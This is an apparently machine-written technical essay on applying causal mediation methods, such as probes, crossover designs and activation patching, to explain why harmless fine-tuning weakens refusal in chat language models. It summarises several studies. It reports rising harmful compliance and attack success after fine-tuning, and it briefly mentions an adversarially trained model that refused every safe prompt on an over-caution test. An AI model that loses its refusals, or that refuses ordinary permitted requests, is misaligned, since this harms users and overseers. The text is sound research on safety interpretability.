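In an invented example, half of the fine-tuning runs make large updates to the weights and half make small ones. The harm readout fades in 80% of the models with large updates and 20% of those with small ones. Harmful compliance is 60% after a large update and 20% after a small one, whether or not the readout fades. The readout therefore has no effect on compliance, and the true indirect effect is zero.

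| Fine-tuned models | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| All | 40% |
| Readout faded | 52% |
| Readout intact | 28% |

The readout is intact in the aligned model, so the formula gives a compliance rate of 28% for the hybrid. It therefore attributes 40 − 28 = 12 percentage points of harmful compliance to a readout that has no effect on it. Choosing the training recipes at random wouldn't fix this error, because the size of the update could still affect both the readout and refusal within every recipe.

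Comparing only models with equally large updates would remove the error in this example. Update size is a treatment-induced confounder, which would normally rule out this adjustment, but a collection that descends from a single aligned model can be an exception. That model has one average readout, m₀, so the hybrid outcome Y(1,M(0)) is Y(1,m₀), with the mediator at the same value for every unit. *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* (2024) notes that the controlled direct effect, which also holds the mediator at one value, can be estimated despite treatment-induced confounders if researchers have observed them.

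It is hard to observe all the confounders. A single number for the size of an update captures little of a change to billions of weights. The style of the data can also confound the result, because training on short, obliging answers might shift the probe's readout and, separately, make the model less inclined to refuse. Holding the dataset, learning rate and number of steps constant leaves only the random seed to vary, and a different seed changes the whole update at once.

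Positivity is also an obstacle, because the aligned model's readout is always m₀. Checkpoint data therefore cannot show how the aligned model's behavior would change if its readout faded. This change is the pure indirect effect, and any regression estimate of it is an extrapolation.

The same difficulty arises across prompts within one model. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that if activations at some layer predict refusal, an earlier layer may represent another concept that affects both. No observational study can rule out every such cause, so Imai, Keele and Yamamoto recommend asking how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn the result. They express its strength as a correlation between the error terms of two regressions.

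### Parallel and crossover experiments

Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto show that manipulating the mediator, the obvious remedy, helps less than it seems to, and that the details of the design matter.

Showing in one experiment that a treatment changes a mediator, and in another that changing the mediator changes the outcome, does not establish that the treatment works through the mediator, although researchers often draw that conclusion. Both experiments measure average effects, and the average indirect effect can be negative even when both averages are positive. Likewise, showing that fine-tuning shifts a language model's activations along a direction, and that pushing activations along that direction changes refusal, does not establish that fine-tuning changes refusal through that direction.

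Averages can mislead badly, as a variant of one of their examples shows. Suppose the aligned model refuses every harmful prompt regardless of the mediator's value, and there are equal numbers of two kinds of prompt.

| Kind of prompt | M(0) | M(1) | Fine-tuned model complies if |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | M = 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | M = 0 |

Suppose fine-tuning makes a model comply with every prompt, and restoring the mediator M to its original value for each prompt would make the model refuse every one. The total indirect effect is then 100%. But suppose also that M averages 0.5 both before and after fine-tuning, and that setting M to 1 for every prompt produces exactly as much compliance as setting it to 0. The averages then show no effect of fine-tuning on M and no effect of M on compliance.

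In the *parallel design*, researchers split participants at random into two groups. They randomise only the treatment in one group, and both the treatment and the mediator in the other. The average indirect effect is then the total effect minus the average controlled direct effect, but only if the treatment and mediator do not interact in any individual. In the example above, this subtraction gives 100% − 50% = 50%, which is neither the total indirect effect of 100% nor the pure indirect effect of 0%.

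The human experiment closest to activation patching used magnetic pulses to change activity in part of the prefrontal cortex while people considered fair and unfair offers in the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto discuss the experiment as a possible use of the parallel design, with the fairness of the offer as the treatment, brain activity as the mediator and rejection as the outcome. The pulses had less effect on responses to fair offers than to unfair ones, so the no-interaction assumption looked doubtful. The stimulation could show that the region influenced decisions, but not how much of the effect of unfairness passed through it.

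The *crossover design* gives each person both treatments. In the first period, researchers assign the treatment at random and record the mediator and the outcome. In the second, they give the person the other treatment while holding the mediator at the value they recorded. If T is the treatment in the first period and Y₁ and Y₂ are the outcomes in the two periods, then

TIE = E(Y₁ | T = 1) − E(Y₂ | T = 0)

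PIE = E(Y₂ | T = 1) − E(Y₁ | T = 0)

Someone with T = 0 receives the treatment in the second period while the mediator stays at its untreated value, so Y₂ is the hybrid outcome Y(1,M(0)). Cross-model patching does the same with prompts instead of people.

| Design | Counterpart with two models | Assumptions beyond random treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Single experiment | Compare readouts and refusals without changing anything | The mediator is as good as random |
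| Parallel | Set a direction to chosen values in both models | The manipulation has no effect of its own, and no prompt shows an interaction |
| Crossover | Patch each prompt's activation from one model into the other | The manipulation has no effect of its own, and the first run leaves no trace in the second |

A hiring study shows why it matters that the crossover design uses each unit's natural value of the mediator. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers invented résumés under typically white or typically African American names, and those with white names got more calls. The researchers chose the qualifications, so they measured a controlled direct effect, which was larger for résumés with better qualifications. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto suggest sending out the real résumés of Black applicants, then sending them again with only the names changed. This would measure the effect of race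 at the qualifications those applicants actually have.

In a crossover experiment on people, the first period may affect the second. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) considers this design for surveys and calls the absence of carry-over a strong assumption, which researchers might make more plausible by interviewing people again weeks later. A language model with fixed weights carries nothing over from one run to the next once the software clears its stored activations, and researchers can check this by repeating a run.

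Both designs also require that the manipulation affect the outcome only through the mediator. In the brain study, every participant wore the same apparatus and none knew whether they were receiving pulses. A simple counterpart for patching is to overwrite a model's activation with its own value, which should leave the output unchanged. Passing this test rules out faults in the procedure, but it doesn't show that activations taken from another model have the same effect as they did in that model.

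### Swapping a complete activation

The crossover design works best when the mediator is a complete activation, such as the residual stream after layer 20 at every token position. A researcher runs the aligned model, saves the stream, and writes it into the fine-tuned model at the same layer. Later layers take only the stream as input, so this is equivalent to running a composite model with the aligned model's first 20 layers and the fine-tuned model's remaining layers.

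Because researchers compute the hybrid outcome Y(1,M(0)) for each prompt, they don't need cross-world independence to infer it or positivity to ensure that it appears in the data. Confounders that affect M and Y across prompts don't bias the comparison, because each prompt serves as its own control. The composite model also resembles what Andrews and Didelez call *separable effects*, an approach that divides the treatment into one component that acts through the mediator and another that acts by other routes. In medicine, it is often hard to imagine how a drug could be divided this way. In fine-tuning, the components are the weight changes before and after layer 20, and researchers can install either without the other.

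If a model chooses its words at random, two runs may differ by chance, so researchers should compare probabilities, always take the most likely token, or average over many samples. In a long reply, the patched model may write something that the aligned model didn't, and then there are no saved activations for the new tokens. The composite model avoids this problem by passing the new text through the aligned layers. Patching only the prompt positions tests a narrower mediator, and the fine-tuned early layers can still influence the reply as the model writes it.

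The result also applies only to the prompts and models in the experiment. Computing an effect exactly for one pair of models doesn't show that another fine-tuning run, even with the same data and a different seed, works through the same layer.

### The recanting witness

Researchers often patch something smaller than the whole stream, such as one attention head. They can still compute the hybrid outcome exactly, but it is harder to tell which causal path they have measured.

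Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, use the AIDS drug AZT to explain the difficulty. In their example, AZT can cause pneumonia, which affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics doctors give for it. To work out how AZT would affect survival if antibiotic use stayed as it would be without AZT, we would have to give pneumonia the value it would have with AZT on the direct path to survival, and the value it would have without AZT on the path through antibiotics. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a *recanting witness*. The treatment affects it along a path under study, and it affects the outcome along both a path under study and a blocked path.

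They prove that experiments on separate groups cannot identify an effect with a recanting witness, even if researchers can randomise any variable. Their proof uses two imaginary populations. In both, treatment lowers the share of people with some condition from two thirds to one third. In the first, treatment cures everyone who has the condition and gives it to everyone who doesn't. In the second, treatment cures a third of the population and changes nobody else. No experiment that treats each person once can distinguish the two populations, but effects along particular paths can differ between them.

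Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that the residual stream in a transformer creates a recanting witness for every mediator. A head adds its output to the stream, but a *skip connection* also carries the original stream past the head to later layers. A change from an earlier layer therefore travels both through the head and around it. The same is true of MLP blocks and of partial patches generally. The complete stream at every position is an exception, since nothing passes around it.

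Researchers can run each prompt through both models, so they can see both of the witness's values, which Avin and colleagues' experimenters could not. The remaining problem is interpretation, as a small invented network shows. An early layer produces a refusal signal of strength 4 in the aligned model and 1 in the fine-tuned model. A head copies this signal, and the skip connection also carries it forward. The last layer adds the two copies, and the model refuses if the sum is at least 5.

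| Run | Through the head | Around the head | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 4 | 4 | 8 | Refuses |
| Aligned, with fine-tuned head output | 1 | 4 | 5 | Refuses |
| Fine-tuned, with aligned head output | 4 | 1 | 5 | Refuses |
| Fine-tuned | 1 | 1 | 2 | Complies |

Restoring the head's output repairs the model completely, so the total indirect effect is 1. But fine-tuning didn't change the head, which only passes on damage from the earlier layer. The pure indirect effect is 0, because the skip connection still carries enough of the signal to cause a refusal. The effect of the path through the head therefore depends on the signal in the skip connection, and the patch alone doesn't isolate the head's own contribution.

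Pearl's definition of a path-specific effect suggests a more precise experiment. Researchers choose whether each connection transmits the aligned or the fine-tuned value, rather than replacing a component's output everywhere. For instance, they could restore the early signal only in the head's input. This separates routes that an ordinary patch combines, but researchers still have to state which values the other routes carried.

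### Swapping a direction or a concept

Many explanations concern neither a layer nor a head but a direction, or a concept such as "the model recognises that this request is harmful". If v is a direction of length one and h₀ and h₁ are the aligned and fine-tuned activations, the swap is

h₁ + (h₀·v − h₁·v)v

This changes only the fine-tuned activation's component along v, which is a single number. If the claim is about that number, researchers can again compute the hybrid outcome. For a claim about the concept, they also have to show that changing the number changes the concept and nothing else.

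That can fail in several ways. The direction may also carry information about tone or topic, so the swap changes these too. The same number may represent different things in the two models, especially if fine-tuning rotates the representation of harm, as *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* reported. Combining a component from the aligned model with the rest of the fine-tuned model's activation may produce a state that neither model enters on its own. The patch may then even work through directions the network normally doesn't use.

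All of these are failures of consistency. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (2020) divides consistency into three assumptions, one of which is that Y(a,M(a′)) equals Y(a,m) whenever M(a′) = m. This presupposes that Y(a,m) has a single value. But there may be many ways to set a concept to m, such as moving the activation along a probe's direction, replacing a larger subspace, or editing an earlier layer until the probe gives the desired reading. If these produce different rates of harmful compliance at the same probe reading, "the effect of the concept" is not yet well defined. Comparing them is a useful test, because quite different manipulations would be unlikely to agree if each worked through its own side effects.

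Declaring the assumption satisfied isn't enough. In *Beyond Surface Structure*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2024) used mediation analysis to test whether language models respond to the meaning of a question or to its wording. They state that positivity, consistency and sequential ignorability all hold, but also that changing the meaning without changing the wording is impossible. For example, masking the 50 in "What is 50 times 20?" alters both. To measure the direct effect of meaning, they need a question with the original meaning and the wording that goes with the changed meaning, which they cannot construct. They substitute a question with the original meaning and similar wording, and call the result an approximate direct effect. Strictly, this comparison measures the total effect of changing the meaning and whatever wording changes with it. That equals the direct effect only if the two wordings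 affect the model equally, which their careful matching makes more plausible but doesn't guarantee.

Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto propose *encouragement designs* for mediators that nobody can set precisely. In these designs, researchers randomly nudge the mediator up or down. To study anxiety, they might ask people to write about a frightening experience. A gentle nudge is less likely to have side effects, but researchers can estimate the indirect effect only among people whose anxiety responds to it, and the nudge must influence the outcome only through anxiety. With a language model, researchers could reword a prompt to raise the harm readout, but the rewording would have to leave everything else that affects refusal unchanged, and few rewordings are likely to do that.

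## What can a probe show?

Before researchers can swap a concept such as "this request is harmful" between two models, they have to find it, usually with a probe. Many studies of fine-tuning end at this step and draw a conclusion about why the model stopped refusing from whether the probe's reading changed. A probe can give good evidence that some information is still present after fine-tuning, but further experiments are needed to show that the model acts on it.

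### Decodable is not the same as used

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes the difficulty of interpreting a probe's results to the probing procedure. Researchers fit a separate classifier to a trained model's stored activations, without using the model's own output. A high score may reflect what the activations contain, or only what the classifier can learn.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much the classifier contributes to a probe's accuracy. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the representations of ELMo, an older language model. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a *control task*, in which each vocabulary word had a randomly chosen tag. ELMo can't have encoded these tags, so a probe could learn them only by memorising words. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags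 and 71.2% on the random ones. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its success on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo. The gap between the two scores is the probe's *selectivity*. Barez and colleagues still describe control tasks as a baseline for judging probes.

A control is only useful if the probe can take the same shortcut on it as on the real task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control, so the control mostly tests memorization. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the likely shortcut was a state's position in a chain of reasoning, so one control shuffled the labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels still scored higher, by 0.28 on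 average for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Memorising is less of a worry with harmful requests, because a probe can't predict a random label for a request it has never seen. It is more likely to use style as a shortcut. If all the harmful requests come from one dataset and all the harmless ones from another, a probe can succeed by telling the datasets apart.

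Even a well-controlled probe does not show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still decode tense from one of these models with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a model trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Most of this information came from the models' pretrained word vectors. When the models learned their word vectors from scratch, the two accuracies fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, where chance is 50%.

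The same problem applies to safety probes, since harmful and harmless requests are already separable in base models, which have had no safety training. A probe on a chat model may be detecting a distinction learned in pre-training, whether or not refusal depends on it.

### Frozen and refitted probes

After fine-tuning, researchers can either apply the aligned model's probe unchanged or fit a new one to the fine-tuned model's activations. These two approaches can give very different results. For example, suppose each activation consists of two numbers. In the aligned model, activations average (0, 0) for harmless requests and (4, 0) for harmful ones, so the probe uses the first number. Suppose also that fine-tuning doesn't move the activations for harmless requests, and that the spread around each average is the same in every direction.

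| Harmful average after fine-tuning | What happened | Gap, frozen probe | Gap, refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | Nothing | 4 | 4 |
| (2, 0) | The gap shrank | 2 | 2 |
| (2.4, 3.2) | The gap rotated by 53° | 2.4 | 4 |
| (0, 4) | The gap rotated by 90° | 0 | 4 |

A frozen probe shows whether the information is still where it was in the aligned model, while a refitted probe shows whether it is still linearly available anywhere in the activation. Using both can distinguish a rotation of the representation from a real loss of information.

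Neither the frozen probe nor the refitted one shows what the fine-tuned model's later layers respond to, because fine-tuning changes those layers too. If fine-tuning rotates the direction by 90°, the later layers might adapt to the new direction, and the model would still refuse even though the frozen probe detected nothing. Or those layers might still depend on the old direction, and the model would stop refusing even though the refitted probe worked perfectly.

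### The same request at two positions

In November 2026, Cao and colleagues made the largest comparison of this kind. They fine-tuned eight chat models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on five harmless datasets. Three datasets contained general instructions (Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca) and two covered specific tasks (school mathematics and medical exam questions). They did three LoRA runs for each model on each dataset, 120 in total, with 200 training steps and 1,600 examples per run. In another 18 runs, they trained all the weights of two of the models.

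Instruction data caused most of the increase in harmful compliance. Alpaca raised it by at least 10 points in all 21 of its LoRA runs on the seven models without a mixture-of-experts design. The task datasets rarely raised it that much, except for school mathematics in OLMo-2-13B. The most compliant LoRA model answered 91.7% of harmful requests.

Cao and colleagues fitted linear probes on each aligned model, using 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests, then froze the probes and tested them on 576 other requests. They read the residual stream at the last token of the request and at the last token before the reply. The second token belongs to the chat template, the fixed text that marks the start of the assistant's turn.

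Ranking accuracy was too close to perfect to show gradual changes, so they measured how far apart the two classes were:

d′ = (mean harmful score − mean harmless score) / pooled standard deviation

*Retention* is d′ in the fine-tuned model divided by d′ in the aligned one. It equals 1 if the frozen probe separates the classes equally well in both models.

At the request's last token, retention stayed between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 models, including those that answered most harmful requests. At the template's last token, median retention was 0.38 in the models whose refusal had weakened and 0.87 in the others. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, while harmless ones had stayed in place. In the weakened models, the gap between the harmful and harmless averages shrank to a median of 53% of its original size, and the spread grew by 30%. With the old threshold, the probe missed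 a median of 39% of harmful requests at this position, compared with at most 3% at the request's last token.

The loss closely followed behaviour. Across all 138 models, the rank correlation between the rise in compliance and retention at the template token was −0.87. Among the fine-tuned versions of each of the eight models, those with weakened refusal all retained less than those whose refusal had not weakened, though sometimes by a narrow margin. The scale differed between models, so retention can rank versions of one model but can't be converted into a compliance rate. Versions of Gemma-3-12B whose compliance had risen by at most 8 points retained as little as 0.42, while versions of Qwen3-32B retained 0.57 to 0.76 after rises of 11 to 20 points.

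The same pattern appeared among the requests to a single model. On a scale where the aligned model's average is 0 for harmless requests and 1 for harmful ones, the requests that fine-tuned models answered had a median position of 0.39 at the template token, and those they refused had a median of 0.62. At the request's last token, the answered requests were still at 0.95.

Cao and colleagues repeated the measurement in several ways. These are median retentions, with "weakened" and "held" referring to refusal.

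| Measurement | Request, weakened | Request, held | Template, weakened | Template, held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen linear probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Refitted linear probe | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Frozen nonlinear probe | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Harmful and harmless requests of equal length | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| Unsafe requests paired with similar safe ones | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
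| Requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Control: probe for request length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The refitted probe recovered only part of the loss at the template token, so the harmfulness information had partly moved and partly faded. On unsafe requests paired with similar safe ones, the gap between weakened and unweakened models was much smaller (0.80 against 0.96).

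The control probe, which distinguished long requests from short ones and had nothing to do with harm, also lost much of its separation at the template token. Fine-tuning disturbs this position in general, and somewhat more in models that refuse less, so a weaker harmfulness reading there could partly reflect that disturbance. The harmfulness result still stands out because that probe kept more of its separation than the length probe where refusal held, and less where refusal weakened.

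### Fine-tuning did not erase recognition

One of the five proposed explanations is that the fine-tuned model's activations no longer separate harmful from harmless requests. Probes can test this explanation even though they measure only whether information is present, not whether the model uses it, because the explanation is only about whether the distinction is present. If the distinction had disappeared at the request's last token, the frozen probe should have failed there, most severely in the most compliant models. It didn't fail, and retention at that position was nearly unrelated to the rise in compliance.

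The probes may still have been detecting something that accompanies harmfulness rather than harmfulness itself. Cao and colleagues found that their near-perfect scores depended partly on the datasets. On requests from sources not used to train the probes, ranking accuracy was only 0.83 to 0.96 even in the aligned models, and 0.67 to 0.93 when the harmless requests were written to look harmful. Retention on these new sources was also lower, at 0.84 in the weakened models. A modest loss of recognition is therefore possible, but it is small compared with the change in behaviour.

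A linear probe could also miss a more specific loss, because the model may have several representations of harm and the probe may not read the one that leads to refusal. So the result is strong evidence against wholesale forgetting during harmless fine-tuning of these models, but weaker evidence that every safety-relevant representation survived.

### Why the template token is ambiguous

Cao and colleagues rightly and explicitly make no causal claim about the correlation of −0.87 at the template token, even though it looks like evidence that fine-tuning weakens a signal and that the weaker signal lets harmful requests through.

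A probe fitted at the position where the reply begins may separate harmful from harmless requests by detecting the coming refusal, because aligned models usually refuse only the harmful ones. If so, any training that changed how replies begin would lower the probe's reading, whatever the mechanism. Cao and colleagues' data support this interpretation. In aligned models, the template probe flagged 47% to 83% of harmless requests written to look harmful, which such models tend to refuse, while the probe at the request flagged only 1% to 6%.

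One of their examples fits it too. When they asked a fine-tuned Llama model how to grow antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home, the reading fell from 0.97 to 0.30. The model still declined, but in different words, opening with a warning about the practice instead of a stock refusal.

In five of the eight models the loss was visible by the middle layers, so it wasn't just a last-layer effect of computing the next token. But layers well before the last could already determine how the response begins. Even if the state at this position does cause the refusal, a mediator so close to the outcome explains little. We would learn that the model complied because it had become inclined to comply, but not what changed that inclination.

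A shared cause is also possible, as in the earlier invented example where large updates both faded a readout and weakened refusal. The fall in the length reading suggests that something like this happens, but some of the data count against the simplest shared causes. In four combinations of model and dataset, refusal weakened with some random seeds and held with others, and each time the seed that weakened refusal also retained less. The dataset and training recipe were the same across seeds, so neither explains the difference. The overall size of an update also can't explain why one request drifted further than another in the same model. Other shared causes could, such as a resemblance between certain harmful requests and the instructions in the training data. A sensitivity analysis can estimate how strong such a cause would have to be.

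Retention fell earlier than refusal did, but this timing fits three explanations equally well. The drop in retention may cause the loss of refusal, both may share a cause, or retention may be an early measurement of the answer. In 22 LoRA runs that ended with weakened refusal, median retention at the template token had fallen to 0.50 after only 25 of the 200 steps, close to its final 0.45, while harmful compliance had risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points. Any continuous measure of the inclination to refuse would move before a yes-or-no measure of refusal. For example, if every harmful request starts with a refusal margin of 4 and the model complies once the margin falls below zero, training can cut the margin to 2 without changing a single answer.

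### Activations can move without explaining behaviour

Other studies report how far a representation has moved, often as an angle. In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry* (April 2026), Lan, Li and colleagues tested whether that distance explains how well a model resists attack. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B with ordinary supervised fine-tuning and, separately, with adversarial training that kept generating new attacks. In each run they measured how far a three-dimensional subspace of refusal-related directions had rotated from its position at an early reference checkpoint. They measured attack success as the share of a fixed set of adversarial prompts that worked.

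| Training | Largest rotation by step 500 | Attack success at the reference | Attack success at step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.3° | 64.0% | 57.8% |
| Adversarial | 42.6° | 0% | 25.0% |

Lan and colleagues argue from the final values that drift doesn't explain robustness. Those values alone are weak support, since the run with more drift ended up less robust, as one would expect if drift reduced robustness. The changes within each run are better evidence, because attack success fell slightly in the run with the larger rotation and rose substantially in the run with the smaller one.

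That is enough to reject a simple rule that more rotation means more lost safety, but it doesn't show that rotation is harmless. Lan and colleagues used one model and one random seed, and chose the candidate directions separately for each run, so the two angles aren't strictly comparable. The adversarial run's perfect start is also less impressive than it looks, because at that point the model refused every safe prompt in a test for excessive caution.

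Angles and distances can also pick up changes that have nothing to do with safety. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, examined comparisons between base models and their chat versions. Researchers usually give the chat model its chat template and the base model plain text, so the difference in activations includes the effect of the formatting. Nakamura compared this naive measurement with two corrected ones:

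naive shift = h_chat(formatted) − h_base(plain)

template-controlled shift = h_chat(formatted) − h_base(formatted)

difference-in-differences = template-controlled shift on a harmful request − average template-controlled shift on harmless requests

In three model families, the naive shift in one layer's activations appeared to spread over 2.0 to 3.9 times as many directions as the template-controlled shift, counting the directions needed to capture 95% of the variation.

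Even with the template matched, the main direction of the shift was not specific to safety. Its cosine similarity to the model's refusal direction, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated, remained between 0.18 and 0.39. With the difference-in-differences, it rose to 0.50 for Qwen, 0.77 for Llama and 0.86 for Gemma. Some of that agreement follows from the definitions. On average, the difference-in-differences equals the harmful-minus-harmless contrast in the chat model minus the same contrast in the base model, and Nakamura defined the refusal direction as the chat model's contrast. The method is still a sensible way to remove changes common to all requests, but the high similarity doesn't show that it independently found the refusal direction.

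An aligned model and its fine-tuned version normally share a template, so comparing them avoids the formatting problem unless the system prompt or template changes. Changes common to all requests are still a problem. In the models with weakened refusal, Cao and colleagues found that activations at the request's last token moved by a median of 0.54 times the distance between the harmful and harmless averages. Anyone measuring only this total movement would have reported a large change, even though the separation between harmful and harmless requests stayed intact at that position.

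The size of a change is also a poor guide to its effect. In Llama, the direction that accounted for the second-largest part of Nakamura's template-controlled shift had almost no influence on refusal. Projecting it out moved the refusal rate from 97% to 99%, whereas projecting out the direction that accounted for the largest part lowered the rate to 84%.

### Influence that a probe misses

An activation may also influence behaviour when a decoder finds nothing in it. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied *function vectors*, which make a model perform a task such as naming a country's capital. Nadaf computed each vector by averaging the activations on prompts with 15 worked examples and subtracting the average on prompts with none. Adding this vector to the residual stream of a new prompt can then replace the examples.

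Nadaf also applied the *logit lens*, which feeds an intermediate layer's activations directly into the model's final output step to see which tokens they make most likely. In 10 of 72 task-model combinations, steering worked but the lens could not find the answer in the unsteered model's activations. With the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, adding a vector at layer 4 produced the right capital 88% of the time, but the right token was among the lens's top ten at most 5.6% of the time at any layer.

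Nadaf trained a more flexible decoder, a small neural network, which recovered the answer in 5 of these 10 cases. A control task in the manner of Hewitt and Liang prevented six false discoveries. In the task of naming an object's colour, the network's top ten guesses included the right colour 82% to 88% of the time, but the control scored 88% to 99%, because there were so few colours that guessing the common ones was enough.

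The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The decoders failed to find the answer to the task, but the function vector itself is easy to detect for anyone who already knows it. Part of the gap between steering and the lens may also come from scoring, because steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the first few generated tokens, while the lens was scored on only the next token.

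A change in an early layer can set off a computation whose result appears only many layers later. A layer may therefore contain the change that eventually weakens refusal even if a harmfulness probe finds no difference there after fine-tuning.

### From probing towards mediation

The most direct way to extend a probing study is to intervene on the property that the probe reads. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, an older model that predicts words from their context. They fitted a probe, projected out the directions it used, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label.

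| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends of phrases | 83.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |

The two properties were about equally easy to decode, but only one mattered to the model's predictions at that layer. The control showed that removing random directions would have caused nearly half of the damage that came from removing part of speech. Elazar and colleagues then gave the removed labels back to the model and retrained its output step. For part of speech, accuracy returned to 92.7%, which suggests that the labels could make up for most of what the projection had removed.

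Removing a property tests only whether it is necessary, though. A test of mediation has to set the property to the values it takes in the two models, which Cao and colleagues have already measured. In one Llama model, the template reading for a request about tools for scraping email addresses fell from 0.65 to 0.01 after fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model answered the request. Setting the reading to 0.01 in the aligned model and to 0.65 in the fine-tuned one would test the two indirect effects for that request. Repeating this for every request and averaging the changes in harmful compliance would estimate the effects for the whole set.

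The study should try more than one direction, because many different movements produce the same probe reading. The difference between the class averages is an obvious second choice, and it gave Cao and colleagues almost the same retention as their main probe. Moving equally far along the length probe's direction and along random directions would show how much of the effect would result from any disturbance of that size at this position.

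Better measurements would help even without an intervention. Testing the probe on harmless requests that the aligned model refuses, and harmful ones that it answers, would help show whether the probe detects harmfulness or an inclination to refuse. Recording the probability of a refusal at closely spaced checkpoints, instead of whether the model refused, would make the order of events more informative. Researchers could also make both models begin their replies with the same neutral words. If the fine-tuned model still gave more harmful help, the damage would have to go beyond the choice of opening words, which may be what the probe detects at the template token.

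## Does restoring an activation show where safety was lost?

Cross-model patching copies an activation between the original and fine-tuned models to test whether refusal returns or disappears. Several studies have used it to name the layers where fine-tuning breaks safety. Patching measures a causal effect, but a deep layer's activation depends on every layer before it, so restoring that activation can repair damage that began in a much earlier layer.

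### Patching in both directions

The procedure needs two models with the same architecture and a prompt that both split into the same tokens. The researcher saves an activation from one model, the donor, such as the residual stream after layer 20, and puts it in place of the same activation in the other model, the receiver. The receiver's later layers then compute an output, which the researcher compares with what each model produces on its own.

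With the aligned model as donor and the fine-tuned model as receiver, the experiment tries to restore refusal. With the roles exchanged, it tries to break refusal. Guo and colleagues score both directions by the share of the behavioural gap that the patch closes:

share(ℓ) = (m_ℓ − m_receiver) / (m_donor − m_receiver)

Here m is the *refusal margin*, averaged over prompts, and m_ℓ is its value after a patch at layer ℓ. For the first token of the reply, the margin is the model's highest score (logit) in a list of refusal tokens minus its highest in a list of compliance tokens. If the margin is 6 in the aligned model and −4 in the fine-tuned one, a patch that raises it to 1 closes half the gap.

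Scored this way, restoring measures the total indirect effect as a share of the total effect, and breaking measures the pure indirect effect. Papers on patching use "sufficient" and "necessary" the other way round from Pearl. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes restoring as a test of whether an activation is sufficient to bring back the good behaviour, and breaking as a test of whether it is necessary to keep it. Pearl applies the terms to the harm, so if the harm disappears when the old activation returns, the change in that activation was necessary for the harm.

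### What to copy and how to score it

The simplest thing to copy is the full residual stream after some layer. Copying a single head's output, or only the part of the stream along one direction, tests a more specific claim but may transfer too little to restore refusal. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* compared copying the full state with copying a single direction in models that had stopped refusing after harmful fine-tuning. In OLMo-2-13B, copying either the aligned model's full state after layer 22 or only the direction that captured the largest part of the difference between the models restored refusal on every test prompt. In a Llama model, copying the full state after layer 22 restored refusal on 93% of prompts, while copying the single direction restored it on none. Restoring refusal with a layer's full state therefore doesn't show that one direction in that layer would be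 enough.

It also matters which positions are patched. Guo and colleagues copied the activation only at the first position of the reply, so later attention blocks could still read the prompt's other activations as the fine-tuned model had computed them. The experiments in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* instead copied the state at every position of the prompt and at each new token of the reply. After each step, both models received the token the patched model had just written, which is why the paper calls the method *lockstep* patching. The result is the composite model described earlier, with aligned layers up to the patch and fine-tuned layers above it.

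A logit margin used as the score can show partial recovery, and Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit differences more than other measures. But the margin can also rise because the patch damaged the competing answer. It also covers only the first token, so it can miss cases where a model opens with an apology and then helps.

Judging the whole answer comes closer to measuring what matters for safety, but a yes-or-no score hides partial changes. If every prompt had the margins in the example above, a patch that closed 30% of the gap would seem to have no effect, and one that closed 50% would look like a complete repair.

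### A recovery of 96.9% at the last layer

In September 2026, Guo and colleagues used patching to argue that benign fine-tuning breaks refusal in the last layers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct further on about 10,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals, then fine-tuned all its weights on 100 Alpaca examples. Attack success rose from 0% to 59.6%.

Guo and colleagues first decoded the residual stream after each layer with the logit lens. In the fine-tuned model, the score for refusal tokens still rose through the middle and late layers, but the score for compliance tokens rose earlier and ended higher. They then patched the aligned model's activations into the fine-tuned model one layer at a time. Later layers restored more of the refusal margin, and the last layer restored 96.9% of it. Patching the fine-tuned model's last-layer activation into the aligned model turned the aligned model's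 margin negative. They concluded that the final layer's computation was "the dominant cause of the behavioral change".

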